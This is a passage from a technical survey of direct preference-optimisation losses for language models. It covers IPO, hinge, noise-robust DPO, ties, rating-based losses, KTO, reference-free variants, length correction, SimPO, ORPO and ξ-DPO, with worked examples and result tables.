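The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The loss is zero when the gap $g = h_w - h_l$ equals $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 when $\tau = 0.1$ and 50 when $\tau = 0.01$.

The simplest example in the IPO paper has two answers, each with a probability of 50% under the reference model, and the first always wins. DPO moves all the probability to the first answer at any $\beta$. IPO gives it 99.3% with $\tau$ at 0.1, 62% with $\tau$ at 1 and 51% with $\tau$ at 10. The paper also reports training small three-answer policies on a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. DPO put all the probability on A at every setting. A hand calculation shows that the IPO loss for these pairs is lowest when A, B and C get 45%, 32% and 23% with $\tau$ at 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% with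 $\tau$ at 0.1.

None of these experiments involved a language model, and in practice early stopping already gives DPO some of the protection that IPO builds into the loss. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) later extended IPO to the harder problem of optimisation under constraints.

IPO's finite target can also be too low to correct the reference model's ranking. Chen and colleagues, who measured how rarely DPO corrects these rankings, prove that a pair can have zero IPO loss and still be in the wrong order if the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability more than $1/(2\tau)$ higher than the preferred one. In the earlier example with reference log-probabilities of −60 (preferred) and −40 (rejected), IPO with $\tau$ at 0.1 reaches zero loss when the difference has narrowed from 20 to 15. Reversing the order would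 take a $\tau$ below 0.025. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. With $\tau$ at 0.1, log-ratios of −5 (preferred) and −10 (rejected) also give zero loss, even though the preferred answer has become less likely.

### The hinge loss, and how hard each loss pushes

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a method from about the same time as DPO, stops pushing once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives its loss as

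$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by $\delta$. The second is an SFT term on a good answer $y^*$. This form has no reference model, but DPO software usually applies the hinge to the log-ratios, as $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta g)$, which is zero once the gap $g$ reaches $1/\beta$.

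The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap up, with $\beta$ and $\tau$ set to 0.1. A negative number means that training narrows the gap. To make the columns comparable, the IPO column uses the form $(\tau g - 1/2)^2$, which has the same minimum.

| Gap $g$ | DPO (logistic) | Hinge | IPO (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.099 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0 |
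| 15 | 0.018 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0 | −0.9 |

The DPO push is close to 0.1 when the gap is very negative and falls smoothly towards zero as the gap grows. The hinge push is constant until the gap reaches 10, then drops to zero. The IPO push decreases in a straight line and crosses zero at a gap of 5, so IPO shrinks any gap larger than that.

The same straight line makes IPO sensitive to outliers. A pair with a gap of −50 may well have the wrong label, yet IPO pushes on it 11 times as hard as on a new pair, while DPO pushes only twice as hard. The table also shows that a $\tau$ of 0.1 is a much tighter setting than a $\beta$ of 0.1. DPO still has three quarters of its initial push at the gap where IPO stops, so it isn't fair to compare the two methods with $\tau$ and $\beta$ set to the same value.

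*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with SLiC on Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above.

### Wrong labels

*ROPO* (2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, whether the labellers are people or language models. It also cites an experiment in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. Some of this noise is consistent with DPO's assumptions, because the Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement about answers of similar quality. The model accounts less well for careless clicks that reverse easy comparisons.

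The standard way to model such errors is to assume that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, however obvious the comparison. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss with the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the two answers swapped. Label smoothing, also known as conservative DPO, takes a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

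Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show that this does not recover the loss one would get from clean labels. Their robust DPO subtracts the swapped loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For a pair whose true margin is 1, the clean loss is 0.313. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), robust DPO gives a loss of 0.188 when the recorded label is right and 1.438 when it is wrong. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.313, which equals the clean loss.

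The two corrections have opposite effects on the gradient. Conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from DPO's weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1:

| Margin | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

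Conservative DPO therefore has a finite target, like IPO. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, it stops widening the margin at 2.2, where the implied chance of the preferred answer winning is 90%. Robust DPO keeps widening the margin without limit because its gradient weight stays above 0.125, or above 2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4.

A constant push was also behind the repetitive output of unlikelihood training. Robust DPO relies on wrong labels pushing back just as persistently, which works if what the policy learns from one pair carries over to others. If the network can memorise each pair separately, the pushes don't cancel and the loss can fall without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues prove their guarantees under the assumption that scores are bounded, which rules this out. In their simplest setting, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times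 as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels reversed and 25 times as many with 40%.

For the main experiment, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier decided which completion was more positive. Chowdhury and colleagues then reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average positivity score was:

| Method | Score, out of 1 |
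|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 0.90 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.82 |

The setting suits robust DPO well because the errors are random, their rate is known, and every pair is used to train the same simple behaviour, being positive. IPO's low score is consistent with its sensitivity to outliers, though one task isn't enough to establish the cause.

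Nobody knows the error rate of real labels, so for Anthropic HH the researchers tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and kept 0.1, which worked best for robust DPO. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and conservative DPO by 39.2%. The researchers tested conservative DPO only with the $\varepsilon$ chosen for robust DPO. Still, this experiment is the more relevant of the two because the label noise occurred naturally.

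A single flip rate is a crude assumption, since some labellers make more errors than others. For this reason, *RE-PO* argues against treating all labels as equally reliable. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) replaces the flip rate with a setting that controls how much each pair counts in training. The default of 1 did well in experiments, but the setting may need to be tuned again for other data. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyse how DPO, IPO and SLiC deteriorate with more noise when training runs for a limited number of steps, which is closer to practice than assuming that training converges. They leave the noise-robust losses to future work.

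Hugging Face documents a `label_smoothing` setting for the robust loss and one other, but not for the ordinary DPO loss. Setting it without changing the loss type may therefore do nothing.

### Pairs that are equally good

Sometimes a labeller has no preference. Standard DPO can't use a tie, so developers usually throw such pairs away. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow a third outcome. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a winner only if the difference is large enough to notice:

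$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is set to $\log 3$ (about 1.1), so that two equally good answers tie half the time. With a margin of 1, the preferred answer wins 48% of the time, ties 42% and loses 11%, whereas under Bradley-Terry it wins 73% and loses 27%. The other model, by Davidson, makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

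Training minimises the negative log-probability of the labelled outcome. A win widens the margin, as in DPO, and a tie moves it towards zero. Since the margin measures change from the reference model, a tie in effect trains the policy to keep the reference model's relative probabilities for those two answers.

The experiments covered translation with a 7-billion-parameter model and summarisation with Pythia 2.8B. For translation, the model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. When Chen and colleagues used the ties in ordinary DPO, treating one answer in each as the winner, performance fell at almost every distance from the reference model. With the two new losses, the same ties caused no such drop, and the policy stayed closer to the reference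 model.

This modest benefit shows that ties need not do harm, but a developer with plenty of clear pairs loses little by discarding the ties. None of the ties came from human judges. In the summarisation data, they were the pairs with the smallest margins under an earlier DPO model. Ties look most useful when labels are expensive or the policy tends to drift too far.

### Using how much better an answer is

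Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, score each answer, but DPO uses only which answer scored higher. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, argue that a strong preference, such as for a harmless answer over a toxic one, should count differently from a slight one. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the scores more directly, training the policy with a squared loss so that its implicit reward differences match those of a reward model.

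Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine order and ratings in two main ways. Write $\Delta$ for the preferred answer's rating minus the rejected one's. Ratings DPO (RDPO) subtracts a multiple of $\Delta$ from the margin, and ML-RDPO, named after maximum likelihood, adds a squared term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\Delta\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ML}} = -\log \sigma(m) + \frac{(\Delta - m)^2}{2V}$$

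A smaller $\beta_1$ or $V$ expresses more trust in the ratings. The table compares the losses with $\beta_1$ equal to $\beta$ and $V$ at 1:

| Margin | Rating gap | DPO | RDPO | ML-RDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 | 3.05 | 4.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 8.01 |

A margin of 1 is about right for a rating gap of 1 but far too small for a gap of 4, and both new losses, RDPO and ML-RDPO, reflect that. Only ML-RDPO also penalises a margin that is too large. For a rating gap of 1, its loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2, so its target is finite, though it differs between pairs. ML-RDPO can also learn from ratings of some answers and comparisons of others, whereas RDPO needs both for every pair.

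Ratings help most where comparisons carry little information. With a reward gap of 4, the better answer wins 98.2% of the time, and with a gap of 6 it wins 99.8%. Telling these gaps apart takes hundreds of comparisons, but accurate ratings show the difference at once. This is the intuition behind the main theoretical result. The known error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and accurate ratings remove that exponential dependence. The guarantee weakens gradually as the ratings become less accurate.

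Viano and colleagues tested the losses on Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B and Mistral 7B. Averaged over the three models, RDPO had the highest win rates against the starting models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and ML-RDPO came second, ahead of DPO, IPO and a method that used only ratings. They tuned $\beta_1$ and $V$ on one model and reused the values for the other two, which suggests that these parameters are not hard to set. Language models rated the training answers and also judge both benchmarks, so part of the gain in win rates could come from learning biases common to the raters and the judges.

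Viano and colleagues motivate their paper by observing that a policy should imitate both answers if both are good and avoid both if both are bad. These losses don't fully solve that problem because they use only the rating gap, which can be the same for two excellent answers as for two terrible ones.

### KTO: answers marked good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from labels on single answers, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Chatbot users give these labels but rarely compare two answers. The method came partly from an experiment in which Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with an offline version of PPO, giving every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, so perhaps comparisons weren't essential.

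KTO takes its name and form from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people evaluate gambles. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, each further gain matters less, and losses weigh more than equal gains. KTO uses the log-ratio $h$ of an answer as the outcome and a number $z_0$ as the reference point:

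$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(h - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))\big] & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, $z_0$ is 5 and both $\lambda$ values are 1. A good answer then has a loss of 0.5 if its log-ratio is 5 and 0.27 if it is 15. A bad answer has a loss of 0.27 if its log-ratio is −5.

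KTO is only loosely connected to psychology. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the typical person weighs losses 2.25 times as much as gains. KTO weighs them equally by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a slight emphasis on good answers usually works best.

In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training shifts the whole policy so that a good answer's log-ratio and $z_0$ both rise by 3, the loss does not improve. Measuring the divergence would require sampling, so KTO estimates it from the batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched answers, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched answers have log-ratios of −3, 1, 4 and 2, $z_0$ is 1. Gradients do not pass through this estimate.

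The estimate needs at least two examples on the device at a time, and it is very noisy with only two. If the model has already had SFT on the same good answers, one can set $z_0$ to zero to save the extra forward pass.

KTO also treats surprising labels differently from DPO. Its gradient weight is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \beta(h - z_0)$. This peaks at 0.25 when $u$ is 0 and falls to 0.007 when $u$ is 5 or −5. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −5 almost its full weight, 0.99, while KTO gives almost no weight to an answer labelled good that the policy has made very unlikely. This reduces the effect of wrong labels, but it also means KTO may never learn from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

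### Results with KTO, and when single labels are enough

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the SFT version of Zephyr 7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback, splitting each pair into one good and one bad answer for KTO. In a further run, they kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data and removed every pair. Scores are percentages:

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
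| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |

KTO's gain of 13.5 points over DPO on GSM8K depends on the settings. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut KTO's score to 45.0, and doubling $\lambda_D$ cut it to 43.0. DPO is also sensitive to its settings, and the table has only one DPO run, so part of the gap may come from tuning. This objection doesn't apply to the finding that KTO needs no pairs, since removing them lowered performance by only a few points, even with half the data.

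Two other experiments support this. With Llama 7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers, and KTO still beat DPO trained on all the pairs. With Mistral 7B and conversations from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced dataset, KTO beat the SFT targets in 65.2% of comparisons when trained on all answers and 63.1% when trained on one answer per prompt, while DPO beat them in 60.0%. The margins of error are about 3.7 points, so the one-answer version was at least competitive with DPO, though not clearly better.

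When the numbers of good and bad answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting them so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ is between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad answers and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are their weights. With 1,000 thumbs up, 10,000 thumbs down and $\lambda_U$ set to 1, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. A ratio below 1 may be better for tasks where avoiding bad output matters most, such as reducing toxicity. They also found that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and suggest starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

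KTO is the natural choice when the labels are already on single answers, as in mathematics, where a program can check a final answer without comparing it to another. *Step-KTO* (2025) uses such checks and adds good-or-bad labels for individual reasoning steps. *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to the factual accuracy of reasoning models, and *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to models that do not generate text from left to right.

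If the data already consist of pairs, the choice between DPO and KTO is less obvious. Splitting a pair for KTO labels the rejected answer as bad, even if both answers were good and the labeller only slightly preferred the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the preferences are consistent and contain little noise, and KTO to do better when many people with conflicting tastes supplied the labels. For the case of conflicting tastes, they prove that DPO's optimal policy can favour the answer that only a minority prefers, whereas a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. The practical results are better evidence for KTO than this proof, which compares DPO's optimum with a single step of KTO. DPO's first step also moves towards the majority's choice, and its optimum favours the minority's answer only when the reference model already strongly favoured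 it.

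## Variants without a reference model, length correction, and how the variants compare

Nearly all the losses so far compare the policy with a frozen copy of the model it started from. Some variants replace that copy with another model, update it during training or drop it. Several also make a closely related change, correcting for the length of the answers.

### What the reference model does

In DPO, the reference model affects training only through the weight on each pair, and every margin starts at zero. Without a reference model, the margin starts at $\beta$ times the gap between the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers. For the earlier pair with log-probabilities of −60 (preferred) and −40 (rejected), a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a starting margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. If the two numbers were swapped, the weight would be 0.12. Training without a reference model would therefore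 concentrate on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

The log-probability of a whole answer depends mostly on its length, so a preferred answer that is longer than the rejected one usually starts with a negative margin and a high weight, while a shorter one starts with a low weight. As a result, the policy trains mainly on pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested this with an SFT version of Mistral 7B and the UltraFeedback pairs, tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss. The score is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

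| Training | Best $\beta$ | Score (%) | Ranking accuracy (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 7.6 | 43.5 | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 359 |
| DPO without the reference model | 100 | 12.8 | 69.7 | 745 |

Dropping the reference model improved the ranking but made the answers worse and more than twice as long as DPO's. With $\beta$ at 100, a pair stops affecting training almost as soon as the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one, so the bias towards pairs with a longer winner is strongest. This would explain the length, though Liu, Liu and Cohan point to the token that ends an answer. Without the reference model, the policy gave that token more extreme probabilities, and these differed less between preferred and rejected answers.

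The loss without a reference model provably corresponds to RLHF with a bonus for entropy (randomness) in place of the KL penalty. The bonus keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic, but it doesn't favour fluent text over gibberish.

### Using a stronger reference model

The reference model need not be the starting policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two stronger chat models as references for two SFT models, again with the best $\beta$ for each combination:

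| Policy | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

With a different model as the reference, margins no longer start at zero. The policy has to favour the preferred answer by more than the stronger model does, so that model's preferences influence the training. Each policy did best with the reference from its own family (Tulu 2 7B derives from Llama 2). In both cases the best $\beta$ was 1, far higher than when the reference was a copy of the policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy, but results from two policies and two references are weak evidence for a general rule.

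The practical benefit is also doubtful. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6 by itself, slightly more than the model of the same size trained with it as the reference. The 70B reference raised Tulu 2's score by only 0.7 points. Its tokeniser differs from Tulu 2's, which is possible because DPO needs only the log-probability of the whole answer.

### Updating the reference during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fixed reference model contributes to over-optimisation. As the margin on a pair grows, its weight in the gradient shrinks. If the policy has already begun to shift probability to answers outside the data, the remaining gradient may be too weak to reverse the shift.

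Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), updates the reference. The hard version copies the policy's weights into the reference model every $\tau$ steps, which returns all margins to zero and all weights to 0.5. The soft version blends the two sets of weights after every step:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

In both versions, the KL penalty behind the loss covers only recent movement, and nothing limits the total drift from the SFT model.

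The soft version keeps the reference very close to the policy. If the policy moved equally far at each step, an $\alpha$ of 0.6 would keep the reference about two thirds of a step behind. Margins would stay near zero and each pair's gradient weight near 0.5, much as in ordinary DPO with a tiny $\beta$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that blends the two models' parameters only at intervals, which gives the margins time to grow.

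TR-DPO only partly resembles DPO with a small $\beta$, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ in ordinary DPO did not work as well. In tests with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher than DPO's for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness when both models had the same large KL divergence from the SFT model.

Direct comparisons between TR-DPO and DPO were less one-sided. TR-DPO won eight of twelve and lost four, using Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on two datasets. Each comparison used 500 prompts, so the margin of error on the difference between wins and losses is about 8 percentage points. Most of the differences were smaller than that.

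The gains on Llama 3 8B look much larger. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 15.9% to 21.3% and 20.2%, respectively. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from another paper rather than running DPO themselves. When the same team later tuned DPO carefully on Llama 3.1 8B with the same two datasets, the resulting model scored 19.0% on Arena-Hard. The base models differ slightly, but this suggests that better tuning of DPO could account for more than half of the Arena-Hard gain.

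TR-DPO also needs a second model in memory throughout training, because neither of the earlier ways to avoid one works with a changing reference.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

DPO sums the log-ratios of an answer's tokens, so the same change per token has a larger effect in a longer answer. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio of a 100-token answer rises by 1 and that of a 500-token answer by 5. When preferred answers tend to be longer, training can easily widen the margins by favouring long answers in general.

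Preferred answers can be only slightly longer than rejected ones in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured an average of 79.6 tokens for preferred answers and 75.7 for rejected ones in Anthropic HH, and 37.9 and 35.2 in Reddit TL;DR. Yet Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them even longer.

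An automatic judge may not penalise long answers. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 compared 13B models with an older OpenAI model. The 13B models' win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. This doesn't prove bias, because better models may also write more. But the correlation is why AlpacaEval now also reports a length-corrected win rate.

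The remedy that Park and colleagues propose, R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha$ from the reward for each token in the answer. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the usual margin and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 200 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, and one whose preferred answer is 200 tokens shorter starts with 0.88. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

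R-DPO made answers much shorter than DPO did at the same $\beta$. The win rate rose slightly on Anthropic HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also report gains of nearly 20% on Anthropic HH and 15% on TL;DR for answers of equal length. Those figures compare R-DPO at a low $\beta$ with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.5, which kept answers short by holding the policy close to the reference. The length penalty allows further training without the extra length.

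Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{h_w}{|y_w|} - \frac{h_l}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, so a change of 0.01 per token in log-probability affects the score of a long answer as much as that of a short one. Two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, used this loss, and the second Apertus sweep tested it.

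In ordinary DPO, the gradients for the opening words that two answers share cancel out. Length normalisation divides each answer's gradient by that answer's length, so they no longer cancel when the lengths differ. Training then makes the shared words more likely if the preferred answer is shorter and less likely if it is longer.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) takes a third approach, trying to separate the part of an answer's likelihood that reflects verbosity from the rest. The paper reports answers 10% to 40% shorter than those of other methods, and better performance.

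### SimPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model and normalises for length at the same time. Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-probability per token of the preferred and the rejected answer under the policy. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The target margin $\gamma$ is a positive number by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's. Averaging the log-probability removes most of the length effect that harmed DPO without a reference model. RRHF, a method from about the same time as DPO, already used this idea. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, it ranks several answers by average log-probability and adds an SFT term on the best one.

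According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the rationale for SimPO is that it trains the same quantity that governs generation, whereas DPO can give a high reward to an answer the policy is unlikely to write. The trained quantity matches generation only approximately, because sampling draws answers according to their total probability, not the average per token.

The difference matters when a pair's answers have unequal lengths. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one 40:

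| | Preferred | Rejected | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −130 | −38 | Rejected |
| Log-probability, policy | −120 | −40 | Rejected |
| DPO reward, $\beta$ = 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.2 | Preferred |
| SimPO reward, $\beta$ = 2 | −2.4 | −2.0 | Rejected |

DPO gives this pair a margin of 1.2, a loss of 0.26 and a weight of 0.23. The pair has little influence on further training because training has already moved the probabilities of both answers in the right direction. SimPO does not compare those probabilities with their starting values. With $\gamma$ at 1, the number inside its logistic function is −1.4, the loss is 1.62 and the weight is 0.80, so the pair is among the most influential in training.

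Like SimPO, length-normalised DPO compares $a_w$ with $a_l$, but it then subtracts $\beta$ times the same gap under the reference model. SimPO replaces that number, which differs for every pair, with a constant $\gamma$.

A simple implementation of SimPO uses less memory than DPO because it doesn't keep a reference copy of the model. But *SimPO* (2024) notes in a footnote that DPO can use as little memory if the reference model's passes run separately from training. Training with adapters also avoids the second copy. SimPO's main saving is therefore the time for the reference pass.

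### ORPO and CPO

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges the SFT stage with preference training, so it can start from a pretrained model. It uses the odds of an answer, $p/(1-p)$, where $p = e^{a}$ is the typical probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -a_w - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, and the second raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected answer's. For the pair above, $p_w$ is 0.30 and $p_l$ is 0.37. The SFT term is 1.2, the preference term is 0.85, and with $\lambda$ at 1 the loss is 2.05. Like SimPO, ORPO keeps one model in memory, and it also needs one fewer training stage.

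Merging the stages seems to cost quality. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with and without a separate SFT stage:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
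| SFT, then ORPO's preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

ORPO did about as well as DPO when it had a separate SFT stage and its loss had no SFT term, so the SFT term seems to have hurt its performance. The best $\lambda$ for one-stage training was 1, the highest value tested. Giving the preference term more weight might therefore have narrowed the gap with DPO.

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a method from machine translation, combines the loss that Liu, Liu and Cohan tested, without a reference model or length correction, with an SFT term:

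$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

It saves as much memory as SimPO, but summing the log-probabilities brings back the length effect. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the example pair has a margin of −8 and a weight of almost 1 only because its preferred answer is longer. If the 40-token answer had been the preferred one, the weight would have been close to 0.

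### Setting SimPO's margin

SimPO replaces the reference model with a number, $\gamma$, that someone has to choose. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, used SimPO to train Pythia 2.8B on two kinds of data, one where the paired answers differed little in quality and one where they differed a lot. Lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% where the differences were small, but hardly changed it where they were large (31.5% to 30.2%). They conclude that the right $\gamma$ depends on the data.

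However, $\beta$ was 2 for the first kind of data and 10 for the second, which changes the effect of $\gamma$. The argument of SimPO's logistic function reaches zero when the preferred answer's average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. With $\gamma$ at 6 and $\beta$ at 2, the geometric mean of the preferred answer's token probabilities has to be 20 times that of the rejected answer's. With the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 10, it only has to be 1.8 times as high. The experiment shows that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ interact, but not how either depends on the data.

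ξ-DPO removes $\beta$ by dividing the gap by the size of the two averages:

$$\rho = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi} = \big(\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi - \rho)\big)^2$$

The ratio $\rho$ lies between −1 and 1, and for the example pair it is −0.09. The LeakyReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, so pairs that have passed the target $\xi$ have almost no further effect. The gradient computation treats the denominator as a constant.

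The target $\xi$ is a high percentile of $\rho$, computed over all pairs under the starting model. Fan and colleagues use the 95th percentile when a strong reward model chose the pairs and the 99.9th when a weaker one did, reasoning that a strong one can separate answers of similar quality. This gave targets from 0.28 to 0.9 on their four datasets. A target of 0.35 means the rejected answer's average log-probability should be about twice as negative as the preferred one's.

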